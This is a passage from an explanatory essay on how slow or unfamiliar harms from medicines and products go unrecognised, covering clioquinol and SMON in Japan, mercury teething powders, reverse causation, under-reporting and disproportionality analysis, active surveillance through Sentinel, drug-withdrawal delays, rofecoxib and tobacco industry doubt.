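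Clioquinol also caused bowel symptoms. Suzuka Hospital's *Explanation and History of Disease* lists severe stomach ache, bloating and constipation, separate from the complaint the patient first took the drug for. *Subacute myelo-optico-neuropathy* (Tateishi, 2000) reports that researchers could reproduce such abdominal symptoms in animals. Patients whose stomachs got worse had an obvious reason to keep taking a stomach medicine, as did their doctors to prescribe more of it.

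Clioquinol even made the disease look contagious. Relatives, doctors and nurses often took the drug to protect themselves, and some of them then developed the disease.

A suspected case in Argentina as early as 1935 had led Switzerland, and then Japan, to classify clioquinol as a harmful substance. Japan dropped the classification in 1939 and expanded production for its army. After the war the authorities approved higher doses, and doctors assumed that the drug stayed in the gut and never reached the nerves. In 1965 a Swiss vet reported that dogs given clioquinol had fits and died. The manufacturer, Ciba (later Ciba-Geigy), warned vets not to use it, but a Tokyo court later found that the company had kept stressing that it was safe for people, according to New Internationalist (1981).

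The breakthrough came from a green discolouration of some patients' tongues and stools. In May 1970, doctors also found green urine containing needle-like crystals in two of these patients. Igata and Toyokura (1971), in *Subacute Myelo-Optico-Neuropathy (SMON) and Chinoform*, describe how a Professor Tamura identified the crystals as clioquinol and the green substance as a compound of clioquinol with iron. The finding also disproved the assumption that the drug stayed in the gut, since it could reach the urine only through the blood.

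A lasting suspicion had taken about 15 years to form, but the steps from the green urine to the ban took about four months. By August 1970 investigators had established that SMON patients had taken clioquinol, and that higher doses brought the disease on earlier and made it worse. The health ministry decided on a ban at a meeting of its advisory council on 7 September. New Internationalist reports 23 new cases in 1971 and none in 1972.

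### The stopping test and its limits

The stopping test is powerful because it compares a patient with herself. Her age, constitution and history stay the same, and only the exposure changes. But the test works only if the harm fades once the exposure ends, and it misleads if the illness was about to fade anyway. A relapse on re-exposure, as in Hodges's patient, makes a coincidental recovery less likely, although a doctor can rarely justify causing a relapse on purpose.

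Even when the harm is reversible, people can easily stop using a product for too short a time to notice an improvement. Someone who gives up bromide for a weekend still has 89% of it in their body after the two days, and a level of 1,700 mg/L takes about ten days to fall to 959 mg/L. Meanwhile, the sleeplessness they took it for may return on the first night, and they may reasonably conclude that they need the drug. If they do stop for good, their recovery may be what first makes a doctor suspect bromide. *Transitory Schizophrenias Produced by Bromide Intoxication* recommends a blood test in every acute psychosis because it may be too late to confirm the cause by the time the patient recovers.

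The test fails when the damage is permanent. Clioquinol injures the long nerve fibres of the spinal cord and the optic nerve, which may recover slowly, partly or not at all. Half of the known SMON patients in Japan went back to work within two years, but 10% to 15% could no longer care for themselves. More than 2,000 people were still living with serious neurological symptoms decades after the ban, according to *Change in Activities of Daily Living, Functional Capacity, and Life Satisfaction*, which used examinations from 1993 to 2007. A doctor who took a blind patient off clioquinol and waited a month might have seen no improvement and wrongly concluded that the drug was not the cause.

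Investigators can still run the test on a whole population by stopping the exposure for everyone and counting new cases instead of recoveries. A ban does this, but it is a weak experiment because nobody keeps using the product for comparison, so anything else that changed at about the same time could also explain a fall in cases. An epidemic may already have been declining. Once doctors believe that clioquinol causes SMON, they may also hesitate to diagnose SMON in someone who has not taken it, so recorded cases could fall after a ban even if the drug were harmless.

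### Meade's objections

In 1975, the British epidemiologist T. W. Meade objected that new cases of SMON had begun to fall before the ban on clioquinol, and that many patients had no recorded use of the drug.

Regional figures give the first point some support. *Subacute Myelo-optico Neuropathy (SMON) in Hokkaido, an Epidemiological Study (Report I)* (Kasai, 1973) found that SMON was epidemic in Hokkaido, Japan's northern island, from 1962 to 1966, so the epidemic there had peaked years before the ban. Either an infection that was dying out or a fall in local use of the drug could produce this pattern, and yearly prescription figures for Hokkaido would help to distinguish them. Across Japan, some doctors probably stopped prescribing clioquinol in the summer of 1970, when the green urine became news.

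But an earlier decline does not easily explain why the disease disappeared. Japan had averaged about 700 cases a year since 1955 and had none within two years of the ban. New diagnostic habits cannot explain this either, because people who were going blind and losing the use of their legs would still have come to hospital and been given some other diagnosis.

For the patients with no recorded use, a missing record is poor evidence that they took no clioquinol. Clioquinol was in 186 products, many of which people could buy without a prescription. Doctors often sold medicines from their own stores, patients did not always know what they were taking, and few medical records survived beyond five years. Some of these patients may also have been misdiagnosed, because SMON closely resembles multiple sclerosis and doctors may over-diagnose a disease that is in the news.

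Meade's point does count against the strongest version of the claim, that all SMON patients had taken clioquinol. Suzuka Hospital's history states this, but Igata and Toyokura wrote "almost all". A national research commission, whose 1972 epidemiology report included a nationwide survey of patients' clioquinol use, concluded that the drug had caused the nerve damage in most people with the diagnosis. That conclusion is compatible with a minority who never took it.

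The best reply to Meade is that there is evidence against clioquinol apart from the ban. The Dutch drug-safety centre Lareb reviewed the dose evidence in *Overview of reports of adverse drug reaction associated with clioquinol* (2015). At 600 mg a day, nerve symptoms appeared after 48.8 days on average, and at double the dose they appeared in half the time. The total dose was about 29 g in both cases, as we would expect if the harm depended on cumulative exposure. Igata and Toyokura also produced a SMON-like illness in rabbits with small doses. They could also explain why children seldom had SMON, because four children's clinics confirmed that they rarely gave the drug, and hardly ever for long.

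Ciba-Geigy also argued in 1980, while still selling clioquinol in developing countries, that doctors outside Japan had reported only 40 to 60 cases resembling SMON in 40 years of use by millions of people. *Neurotoxicity of halogenated hydroxyquinolines* (Baumgartner, Gawel, Kaeser and colleagues, 1979) had examined 220 reports from outside Japan and judged clioquinol or a related drug the probable cause in 42 and a possible cause in 69. The company's figure is close to the number of probable cases, but it is a poor guide to how many occurred, because some people with SMON did not know they had it. Some came forward when newspapers in France and Sweden covered the drug's dangers.

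Japan had far more cases of SMON than other countries, most likely because clioquinol was used so heavily there. Japanese doctors prescribed larger doses for longer, and universal health insurance increased prescriptions after it began in 1961 (Kuru 2021, *Fifty years after the identification of the cause of SMON*). The company withdrew oral clioquinol worldwide in 1985.

### Pink disease

Doctors also misidentified the cause of pink disease, or acrodynia, which infants got from mercury teething powders. They variously blamed arsenic, allergies, viruses and ergot, a poisonous fungus that grows on grain. Infants with the disease had painful pink hands and feet, heavy sweating, a racing pulse and intense itching. *Mercury was considered a cure — until it killed you* (Kang and Pedersen, 2017) describes a baby in 1921 who clawed her skin raw and sat up in her cot banging her head with her hands.

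Parents rubbed the teething powders into their babies' gums. The powders contained calomel, a compound of mercury and chlorine. The mercury could cause pink disease, which made babies miserable and could make their teeth fall out. Parents could easily have mistaken the early signs for bad teething and given more powder, although there seems to be no count of how many did.

*Teething Syrups and Powders*, a note from 1870, cites an analysis showing that one English brand was 42% calomel, a mercury compound. Doctors had known for most of the century that mercury medicines could be toxic. The same note describes a six-month-old who was dying after being given two teaspoonfuls of a soothing syrup within ten hours. The doctor suspected the syrup at once, and a chemist found morphine in the bottle. Opium acted within hours of the dose, which made it easier for the doctor to connect the illness to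 the syrup. Doctors did not trace pink disease to mercury until 78 years after the note.

As with SMON, urine tests revealed the cause. Josef Warkany, a children's doctor in Cincinnati, suspected arsenic or thallium and had his patients' urine tested, but the laboratory found mercury. He and Donald Hubbard published the finding in 1948. Other reports soon confirmed that mercury was the most important cause, according to *Mercury in House Paint as a Cause of Acrodynia* (Hirschman, Feingold and Boylen, 1995).

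Manufacturers in the United Kingdom then withdrew their mercury teething powders, and reports of the disease fell dramatically, as Magill notes in *Mercury Poisoning in Children*. This evidence has the same weakness as the Japanese ban, and as with bromism, doctors may have reported a familiar disease less often. British general practitioners who tried to survey pink disease received no reports of it from the south-west of England, so they could not study its link with mercury there. They also did not know exactly when the makers had withdrawn the powders, and without that date nobody could check whether reports fell before or after the withdrawal.

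Pink disease later appeared in cases involving other mercury products. Hirschman and colleagues traced one case to mercury in house paint, and babies in Argentina developed the disease after their nappies were treated with a mercury fungicide. These cases were close to a re-exposure test, and they made it hard to blame teething or a virus. But *Five Hundred Years of Mercury Exposure and Adaptation* calls the link complex, because the mass mercury poisonings in Japan did not produce pink disease. The type of mercury, the dose and the child's susceptibility probably all matter.

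The next case may again go unrecognised, because few physicians now know the disease or consider it as a diagnosis (Brown, Hendley and Ahmad, 2025). The paper describes a man whose mother put mercury powder on his gums for 12 weeks when he was a baby.

### The reverse error

In all these cases people blamed an illness for harm that a product had done. They can also make the opposite mistake and blame a product for an illness that came first. Epidemiologists call this reverse causation. Someone with an undiagnosed brain tumour may take painkillers for the headaches, and an isolated person may talk to a chatbot more. In both cases heavy use may be a result of the problem rather than its cause.

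The effect can be large. Suppose that 100 people in a town of 1,000 are in the early stages of an undiagnosed nervous illness. Sixty of them take a harmless tonic for their nerves, and so do 180 of the 900 healthy people. A year later, doctors have diagnosed all 100. The illness affects 60 of the 240 people who took the tonic (25%) and 40 of the 760 who did not (about 5%). The tonic's users are nearly five times as likely to be ill, although the tonic did not cause the illness. If the sickest people took the most, the tonic would even appear to do more harm at higher doses.

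A patient's illness can lead to drug use that then causes a second illness. *Transitory Schizophrenias* notes that some patients who took bromide for an existing schizophrenia kept taking it long enough to become delirious. A doctor who blamed bromide for both conditions would have wrongly expected stopping it to cure both.

In about 1967, investigators dropped the theory that a drug caused SMON after noting that some patients had taken the drug only after falling ill. This was a sensible precaution against reverse causation, but it delayed recognition of the drug's role by three years.

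Investigators could have found an answer among the relatives, doctors and nurses who took clioquinol as protection. These people had no bowel complaint when they started, so an existing illness cannot explain why they used the drug. The clusters of cases that had seemed to prove an infection were therefore some of the best evidence against clioquinol, if someone asked what the people in them had been taking. Most products have no such group of healthy users, so investigators have to compare users with people who had the same complaint, just as severely, but treated it another way.

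## Why case reports and trials miss slow harm

Once someone suspects a product, investigators have to find out whether its users fall ill more often than they otherwise would. The *background rate* is how often a condition occurs in people who do not use the product. If this rate is close to zero, a few cases are enough to implicate the product, but if it is high, the product can injure many people every year without anyone being able to tell, however alert their doctors are.

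### Thalidomide and the first reporting systems

Thalidomide was a sedative that many women took for morning sickness in the late 1950s. Taken early in pregnancy, it could cause phocomelia, in which a baby's arms or legs are very short or missing. The condition is otherwise so rare that an obstetrician who saw several cases within months had good reason to look for a cause. The damage was obvious at birth, and the mothers had taken the drug less than a year earlier. William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, published his suspicion of the drug in 1961.

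Even so, about 9,000 babies had phocomelia before doctors recognised the cause, according to *Learning how to control biases in studies to identify adverse effects* (Jick, 2008). Hershel Jick, who studied drug safety for four decades, considers this way of discovering harm unacceptably inefficient.

Governments in North America and Europe responded by setting up agencies to collect doctors' suspicions. These agencies use *spontaneous reporting*, which means they wait for doctors, users or companies to report suspected harms. Regulators have withdrawn several medicines mainly because of such reports. The system works best for injuries like phocomelia, which are rare, striking and apparent soon after use.

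### Thirty extra cases among a million users

Suppose a million people use a product for a year, and it may cause a condition with a background rate of 30 per 100,000 a year. About 300 users would develop the condition without it. If the product raises the risk by 10%, there will be about 330 cases.

The number also varies by chance. If cases occur independently, the standard deviation of the count, a measure of its usual variation, is roughly the square root of the expected number, here √300, or about 17. In about 95% of years, a harmless product would have between 265 and 335 cases among its users, so 330 would not look unusual. An agency that watched 1,000 such harmless products would find 330 or more cases for over 40 of them in a typical year.

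Now suppose the 30 extra cases are of a disease nobody has seen before. The expected number is zero, so the first few would attract attention. SMON, the nerve disease that clioquinol caused in Japan, had almost no background rate, so doctors could see that something new was injuring people long before they found the cause.

The calculation works for any product. If *E* is the number of cases expected without the product and *x* is the proportional increase in risk, the excess in standard deviations is:

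*xE* / √*E* = *x*√*E*

A 10% increase reaches two standard deviations when *E* is 400, which takes about 1.3 million users followed for a year. A 5% increase needs four times as many users. If the increase is 10% and investigators follow the original million users for five years, they should find 150 extra cases on top of the expected 1,500. That is 3.9 standard deviations, which would be hard to dismiss as chance.

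But the formula assumes they know the background rate exactly. In practice they have to estimate it from non-users, who may differ from users. Many diseases become more common with age. If a condition becomes twice as common with every eight years of age, users who are on average 1.1 years older than non-users will have 10% more cases even if the product is harmless. More data makes this error more convincing, because the false excess would also reach 3.9 standard deviations after five years.

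No doctor could notice the 30 extra cases. In a country of 60 million people, a practice with 2,000 patients would have about 33 of the million users. Its doctors would see one background case about every hundred years and one extra case about every thousand. A doctor who did see a case would usually be right to blame something else, since the product caused only 30 of the 330 cases, or 9%. Doctors can therefore judge every patient reasonably and still miss the harm.

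### How a suspicion becomes a report

For a single report to reach an agency, several things have to happen:

1. The user falls ill and sees a doctor.
2. The doctor learns that the patient uses the product.
3. The doctor considers that the product may have caused the illness.
4. The doctor takes the time to report it.
5. The report describes the product and the illness clearly enough for the agency to count it.

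Users in many countries can also report harm themselves, but they too must first suspect the product. Someone at the agency then has to notice a *signal*, a pattern in reports or data that suggests a product may be causing harm and needs investigation.

The losses at each step multiply, so if each of the five steps succeeds 70% of the time, 17% of cases end in a report. Thirty cases of an unknown disease would produce about five reports, probably enough for someone to investigate. For a common illness that begins after years of use, the third step may succeed only 1% of the time. Then about one case in 400 leads to a report, and the 330 cases in the example would produce fewer than one report a year.

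These percentages are invented, but researchers have measured the overall share of drug reactions that go unreported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. For specific pairs of a drug and a serious reaction, the median was still 85%.

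Doctors often fail to report even obvious injuries. In toxic epidermal necrolysis, usually a reaction to a drug, large areas of skin come away as if burned. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 episodes over six years reached the national programme. That is still about 27 reports, which can be informative about a disease this rare, so reporting can work for striking injuries even though most cases go unreported.

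Slow harm is probably under-reported even more than Hazell and Shakir's figures suggest. The studies they reviewed could count a reaction as unreported only if the researchers had recognised it as a reaction. If a drug caused a heart attack that everyone put down to age, it would be missing from both the reports and the studies' total of reactions.

A newer American estimate shows how much reporting varies. Alatawi and Hansen (2017), in *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, compared the number of reports with the number of events they expected from how often doctors prescribed each drug. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the share reported ranged from about 0.01% to 44%, depending on the event. For some other drugs it exceeded 100%, so either the expected numbers were too low or people had reported events that the drugs did not cause. An agency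 therefore cannot estimate the true number of injuries by multiplying its reports by a standard factor, because the right factor would be about 2 for one statin reaction and about 10,000 for another.

Reports also tend to concern events soon after a person starts a drug. *Pediatric Drug Safety Surveillance in FDA-AERS*, an analysis of American reports about children, found that 28% of the events occurred on the day the child started the drug, another 19% within a week, and only 20% after more than six months. This suggests a bias against slow harm but doesn't establish it, because dates were available for only about a quarter of the records, children often take drugs for short periods, and many genuine reactions occur early.

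When doctors do suspect a drug, they can be wrong. In a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide, investigators who did not know which patients had received it blamed the treatment for five deaths. Three of those patients had been taking a placebo, according to *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events*, a review of albiglutide's drug class. Five deaths are too few to measure doctors' accuracy, but they show why even a careful report about one patient is weak evidence when people also die of the same thing without the drug.

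### Comparing reports with other reports

The American reporting database moved to a new platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, on 11 March 2026. The FDA is using it to combine reports on medicines, foods, cosmetics, tobacco and other products. Fierce Pharma's *FDA rolls out new streamlined adverse event monitoring system* points out that the agency still does not verify the reports and that nobody can use them to calculate how often a harm occurs. Some cases never reach the database, and it does not record how many people use each product.

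Analysts get round this by comparing reports with other reports. They ask whether a particular illness makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product, a method called disproportionality analysis. In this invented example, they are investigating whether a drug causes liver failure:

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
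| All other drugs | 2,500 | 497,500 | 500,000 |

Liver failure accounts for 2% of the reports about the drug and 0.5% of the reports about other drugs, so the proportional reporting ratio is 4. At the rate for other drugs, the analysts would have expected five reports of liver failure. They have 20, which is a signal worth investigating. Many analysts instead use the reporting odds ratio, which divides the product of one diagonal of the table by the product of the other, (20 × 497,500) / (980 × 2,500), or about 4.1. They also set a minimum number of reports or calculate a margin of error, because one or two reports can produce a high ratio by chance.

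An advantage of this method is that the ratio stays the same if doctors fail to report 94% of liver failures and 94% of all other problems among the drug's users. But the ratio is misleading when doctors are less likely to report one illness than another. Suppose that heart attacks make up 1% of the reports about other drugs. This drug causes heart attacks, but only after years of use, so few doctors connect them with it and they make up just 0.5% of its reports. The ratio is then 0.5, which makes the drug appear to prevent heart attacks.

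Many reports about a minor problem can also hide a serious one, so more reports do not necessarily make slow harm easier to find. If a news story about nausea prompts another 1,000 people to report it, liver failure falls from 2% to 1% of the drug's reports and the ratio drops from 4 to about 2, even though the number of liver failures has not changed. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* suggests that the growth in reports in the European Union since 2012 came mainly from non-serious ones by people outside the health professions.

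### Type C effects

Ronald Meyboom, a Dutch drug-safety specialist, and his colleagues put harms of this sort in their own class, type C. Type A effects, such as drowsiness from a sedative, follow from a drug's known action and usually depend on the dose. Type B effects, such as a severe allergy, are rare and unpredictable. Type C effects make an ordinary disease more common, often after long use. A type C case looks exactly like a case of the same disease with another cause, so examining the patient more carefully does not show whether the drug caused it.

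Sundström and Hallberg (2009), in *Data Mining in Pharmacovigilance*, looked for type C effects in 51,270 Swedish reports. A reporting doctor names the suspected drug and lists the patient's other medicines. Analysts normally count only the suspected drugs, but a drug with a type C effect is likely to be listed among the other medicines, where it appears unrelated to the harm. Sundström and Hallberg therefore ran one disproportionality analysis on suspected drugs alone and another on every drug in the reports.

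Counting every drug produced 449 signals that the usual method had missed, and 18 of them were type C effects. These included heart attacks with diclofenac and sudden death with celecoxib, both painkillers. The usual method produced 248 signals of its own, and none was a type C effect. At the same rate, about ten of the 248 would have been.

The result suggests that evidence of slow harm may already be in the reports, attributed to the wrong drug. Finding it would still be laborious, because an investigator would have to check about 25 of the additional signals for each type C effect found. Counting bystander drugs also raises the risk of reverse causation, in which the illness leads people to take the drug. For example, one pair linked suicide-related events to antidepressants, but depression makes people more likely both to take antidepressants and to attempt suicide.

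### What trials can rule out

A randomised trial accounts for the background rate by including a placebo group, and prevents reverse causation by assigning the drug at random. This is how the 1989 trial of heart-rhythm drugs could show that the drugs were causing deaths doctors had attributed to heart disease. But deaths were fairly common among those patients, and the drugs greatly increased them. Most trials are too small to detect a rare harm or a slight increase in a common one.

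For harms that hardly ever occur without the drug, statisticians use the rule of three. If none of *n* people in a trial suffers a particular harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/*n*. If each person's risk is *p*, the chance that all *n* escape the harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. If the risk were higher than 3/*n*, the trial would therefore have had a better than 95% chance of at least one case.

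If 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none suffers liver failure, the risk could still be 1 in 1,000. At that rate, there would be 1,000 cases among a million users. The same limit applies to a chatbot trial with 3,000 users.

Trials must be far larger to detect an increase in an ordinary disease, because cases will occur in both groups and investigators have to find a difference between them. The earlier condition had a background rate of 30 per 100,000 a year and a 10% increase in risk. A one-year trial would need about 5.5 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual standard of statistical significance. If the illness affected 1% of people a year, as heart attacks may in an elderly population, the trial would still need about 165,000 in each group.

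Enrolling more people cannot make up for ending a trial too soon. Jick's group found that taking oestrogen after the menopause raised the risk of cancer of the womb lining more than eightfold, but only after four years of use. A two-year trial with ten million women would have found no increase. The rule of three also covers only the period observed, so a six-month trial in which nobody falls ill sets no upper limit on the risk in the fifth year.

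Trial participants also differ from later users. Researchers often exclude people who are very old, have poor kidney function or take several other drugs. With bromide, failing kidneys or a low-salt diet could make a tolerable dose poisonous. Trial participants also take a set dose under supervision, whereas one of Hodges's patients more than doubled her bromide dose on her own. Stricker and Psaty (2004), in *Detection, verification, and quantification of adverse drug reactions*, suggest that most experts would agree that widely marketing a new drug is a large experiment on a population. Unlike a trial, it has no control group unless someone assembles one.

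### Following users instead of waiting for reports

In *active surveillance*, investigators follow a defined group of users, record every illness, and then compare the group's outcomes with those of other people. This does not depend on anyone suspecting that the product caused a particular illness and reporting it.

Jick started a programme of this kind in 1966. Nurses on hospital wards recorded every drug patients received and everything that happened to them. By 1982 the programme had covered about 70,000 patients in some 40 hospitals across seven countries. In 1974 Jick reported that serious reactions were surprisingly infrequent among the first 11,500 patients, who had received over 100,000 courses of drugs. The finding was reassuring about sudden reactions, but a hospital stay is too short to reveal harm that takes years to develop.

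The programme partly overcame this by asking patients what they had taken at home. The Boston researchers used the answers in case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with similar people who do not, to see whether the first group used a product more often. They linked oestrogen with gallbladder disease in this way. But the nurses were expensive, and after 15 years the programme stopped collecting data on the wards.

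Computer records made it much cheaper to follow people for years. In 1978 Jick's group began working with a Seattle health plan that had about 300,000 members and held computer records of their prescriptions and hospital stays. To get the first result, the oestrogen finding, the researchers had to separate long-term users from recent ones. If only one woman in 20 had taken oestrogen for more than four years, an eightfold risk in that group would have raised the average risk among all users by just 35%.

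### Sentinel and its gaps

The largest American system of this kind is Sentinel, which the FDA set up after Congress ordered it in 2007 to monitor products actively. Its data come mainly from insurance claims, which record diagnoses, treatments and prescriptions. In October 2025 it was receiving new data on 138.7 million people, according to the Sentinel Initiative (2025).

That is enough people to detect even the small increase in the earlier example. If 1% of them used the product, there would be about 1.4 million users and 416 expected cases a year. A 10% increase would be two standard deviations after one year and 4.6 after five, if investigators could estimate the background rate accurately.

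So far the FDA has mostly used Sentinel to check suspicions that arose elsewhere. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) describes a published case report of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment with nadolol, a drug that slows the heart. The case prompted the FDA to use Sentinel's large database to study low blood sugar in children on nadolol and similar drugs, and the agency then approved a change to the labels.

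The FDA also scans the records for unsuspected harms, mainly from widely used new drugs. By the time of the 2025 assessment, two scans had produced statistically significant alerts, and the FDA had decided that neither needed further evaluation. The drugs may have been safe, or the scans may not have been sensitive enough. An older product could cause slow harm without ever being included in a scan.

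When the FDA considers a possible harm, it also records whether Sentinel's main analysis system can investigate it. The Sentinel Operations Center lists the reasons it could not between 2022 and 2024, leaving out most concerns about pregnancy. They include the following, and one concern can have several reasons:

| Reason | Safety concerns affected |
|---|---|
| Too little clinical data, such as laboratory results | 60 |
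| Diagnosis codes could not identify a condition adequately | 43 |
| People not followed for long enough | 25 |
| No record of over-the-counter medicines | 9 |

Follow-up was too short mostly in studies of cancer. Sentinel held 1.5 billion person-years of data in October 2025, but they came from 516 million separate periods of insurance, averaging 2.9 years each. People who change insurers may also get a new identifier, and then investigators cannot connect what they took under the old plan with an illness under the new one. Many people stay with one insurer for much longer than average, but a study limited to them is smaller, and they may not be typical.

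The figure of nine for over-the-counter medicines understates the problem, because the FDA makes most of these assessments when approving a new drug. In all nine cases, investigators needed data on over-the-counter medicines to adjust for them in a study of something else. If the suspected product is itself sold without a prescription, insurance claims contain almost no record of who uses it. Sentinel could not have identified the buyers of Bromo-Seltzer, and could have identified only some of the Japanese patients who took clioquinol. The Sentinel Operations Center thinks the present system is unlikely ever to fill this gap.

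Prescription records have a similar weakness, because they show that someone collected a drug but not that they took it. If 40% of the recorded users never take the product, a true increase of 10% appears as 6%, and investigators need nearly three times as many people to detect it.

Active surveillance of health records does not always outperform spontaneous reporting. *Evaluating performance of electronic healthcare records and spontaneous reporting data* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2014) found that spontaneous reports distinguished real harms from false ones better than health records did when all the accumulated data were used. But those data included reports that doctors sent in after a regulator had announced the harm, which cannot help to discover it. When the study used only data from before the regulator acted, the results depended on the type of data and the type of reaction.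 Health records are likely to be most useful for common illnesses, which doctors seldom think to report.

Researchers cannot correct for differences that a database does not record, however large it is. The Sentinel Operations Center reports that the second most common obstacle, after difficulty in identifying the illness itself, is missing information on how users differ from other people. Insurance claims, for example, record smoking poorly. If a product's users smoke slightly more than other people, they may have 10% more heart attacks for that reason alone, and adding another hundred million people to the database would not show that smoking was the cause.

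## Why evidence of harm does not lead promptly to action

The last stage of the recognition lag, from established cause to action, took at least 45 years for bromide. Prescription medicines found to cause harm usually leave the market faster, but delays of several years are common.

### How long withdrawal takes

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched regulators' websites, World Health Organization lists, textbooks and medical databases for medicines that companies or regulators had withdrawn over suspected side effects. They then looked up when each medicine went on sale, when someone first reported the side effect, and when any country first withdrew it. The median intervals were:

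| Interval | All 462 medicines | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

For the middle half of all the medicines, the delay from first report to withdrawal ranged from 1 to 15 years. Some of that time was needed to establish the cause, since a first report may be only one doctor's suspicion. But regulators often acted without much more evidence than that, and for 71% of the medicines, case reports were the best evidence available before the withdrawal.

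First reports of harm have come sooner for newer drugs. But among drugs launched after 1960, the delay between report and withdrawal did not consistently shrink, even though the review's method makes delays look shorter for newer drugs. A drug launched in 2000 was included only if it had been withdrawn by 2014, so it could not show a 20-year delay. The review also leaves out non-prescription medicines, such as Bromo-Seltzer, and harmful medicines that no country has withdrawn. Typical delays are therefore probably longer than the table suggests.

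Countries also disagreed about which medicines to remove. Only 43 of the 462 were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in just one country. European countries withdrew 309 and African countries 63, and African withdrawals tended to come later. Many African regulators have few staff and do little monitoring. But they also publish fewer records, so the review may have missed some of their decisions.

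Reports of deaths did not always lead to quick action either. In *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (2015), the same team studied 81 drugs launched after 1950 and later withdrawn over deaths. For 38 of them (47%), more than two years passed between the first reported death and the first withdrawal. The wider study included the painkiller metamizole, for which the first death was recorded in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974. Sweden brought it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, while some other countries kept it on sale with a new label. Some of this disagreement may be reasonable, because the side effect may be more common in some countries.

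### Rofecoxib and the evidence nobody pooled

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was an arthritis painkiller designed to be easier on the stomach than older drugs. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* gives the chronology. American and European regulators approved it in 1999. In June 2000 the FDA received the results of a trial in which 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The researchers suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. The label gained a warning about heart attacks and strokes in April 2002. In September 2004 a placebo-controlled trial also found a higher risk, and Merck withdrew the drug that month.

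The naproxen explanation was easy to check. If rofecoxib was harmless, naproxen must have prevented four out of five heart attacks, but observational studies available by 2004 estimated that it prevented about 14%.

Most of the other trials had only a handful of heart attacks each, too few to settle the question. But researchers can combine trials and update the result as each new one is completed, which is called cumulative meta-analysis. In November 2004 a Swiss and British team did this with 18 trials that compared rofecoxib with placebo or another painkiller. In 2009 Joseph Ross of Mount Sinai School of Medicine and his colleagues did it with 30 trials that compared rofecoxib only with placebo (Medical Xpress, 2009). In the table, a relative risk of 2 means that patients on rofecoxib had twice the risk of the comparison group.

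| Data available by | Comparison and outcome | Relative risk | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2000 | Placebo or other painkillers, heart attacks | 2.30 | 1.22–4.33 |
| End of 2001 | Placebo or other painkillers, heart attacks | 2.24 | 1.24–4.02 |
| December 2000 | Placebo, heart or clotting events and deaths | 2.18 | 0.93–5.81 |
| June 2001 | Placebo, heart or clotting events and deaths | 1.35 | 1.00–1.96 |
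| April 2002 | Placebo, heart or clotting events and deaths | 1.39 | 1.07–1.80 |
| September 2004 | Placebo, heart or clotting events and deaths | 1.43 | 1.16–1.76 |

The 2004 analysis found a clear excess by the end of 2000, but it relied heavily on comparisons with naproxen. Against placebo alone, the relative risk was 1.04, with a margin of uncertainty from 0.34 to 3.12, which is compatible with anything from strong protection to a tripled risk. Merck's chief executive told the Senate in 2004 that pooled trials had shown no difference from placebo.

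Ross's analysis avoids the naproxen problem, but it used data that outsiders could not have seen at the time. Six of its trials were unpublished and became known only through lawsuits against Merck, according to MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* These six trials included 36% of the patients in placebo-controlled trials before the last one. Merck replied that the methods were flawed and the conclusions wrong. All the researchers who did the analysis had worked as consultants for people suing the company.

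Analysts also have a statistical reason for caution. If they test accumulating data five times at the usual 5% standard, a harmless drug has about a 14% chance of looking harmful at least once. The borderline result of June 2001 would not have proved much alone, but together with the heart attacks in the naproxen trial, it was a strong reason to warn patients and begin a trial designed to measure the heart risk. The evidence probably became strong enough to justify a withdrawal between the end of 2000 and April 2002, so about two and a half to four years of exposure were avoidable.

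By 2004 about 80 million people had taken rofecoxib. A relative risk of 2.24 meant one extra heart attack a year for every 556 trial patients, who had few heart attacks to begin with. Among middle-aged and elderly people in Tennessee's Medicaid programme, whose background rate was eight times as high, the same relative risk meant one extra heart attack a year for every 70 people.

Waiting for data on ordinary users would not have been quicker. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, which used British patients' records, found a significant excess of cardiovascular events only after three years of sales. *The Tell-Tale Heart* found that hospital stays for heart attacks rose within eight months of the drug's launch, but hospitals were adopting a more sensitive blood test in those years, which would have raised the count by itself.

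### Tobacco and organised doubt

Individual studies showed the danger of cigarettes without any need to pool scattered trials. In 1950 an American and a British study linked smoking with lung cancer. In the British study, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 male patients who did not. Of the men with lung cancer, 2 were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others, which gives an odds ratio of (647 × 27) / (2 × 622), or about 14. By 1954 two large studies that followed healthy men had also found more lung cancer among smokers.

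The heads of the main American tobacco companies met in New York in December 1953 and hired a public relations firm. The next month they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. In it they said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and announced a committee to fund research. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." As long as the question seemed open, smokers had a reason to keep smoking and politicians had a reason to wait, so the companies could delay action without showing that cigarettes were safe.

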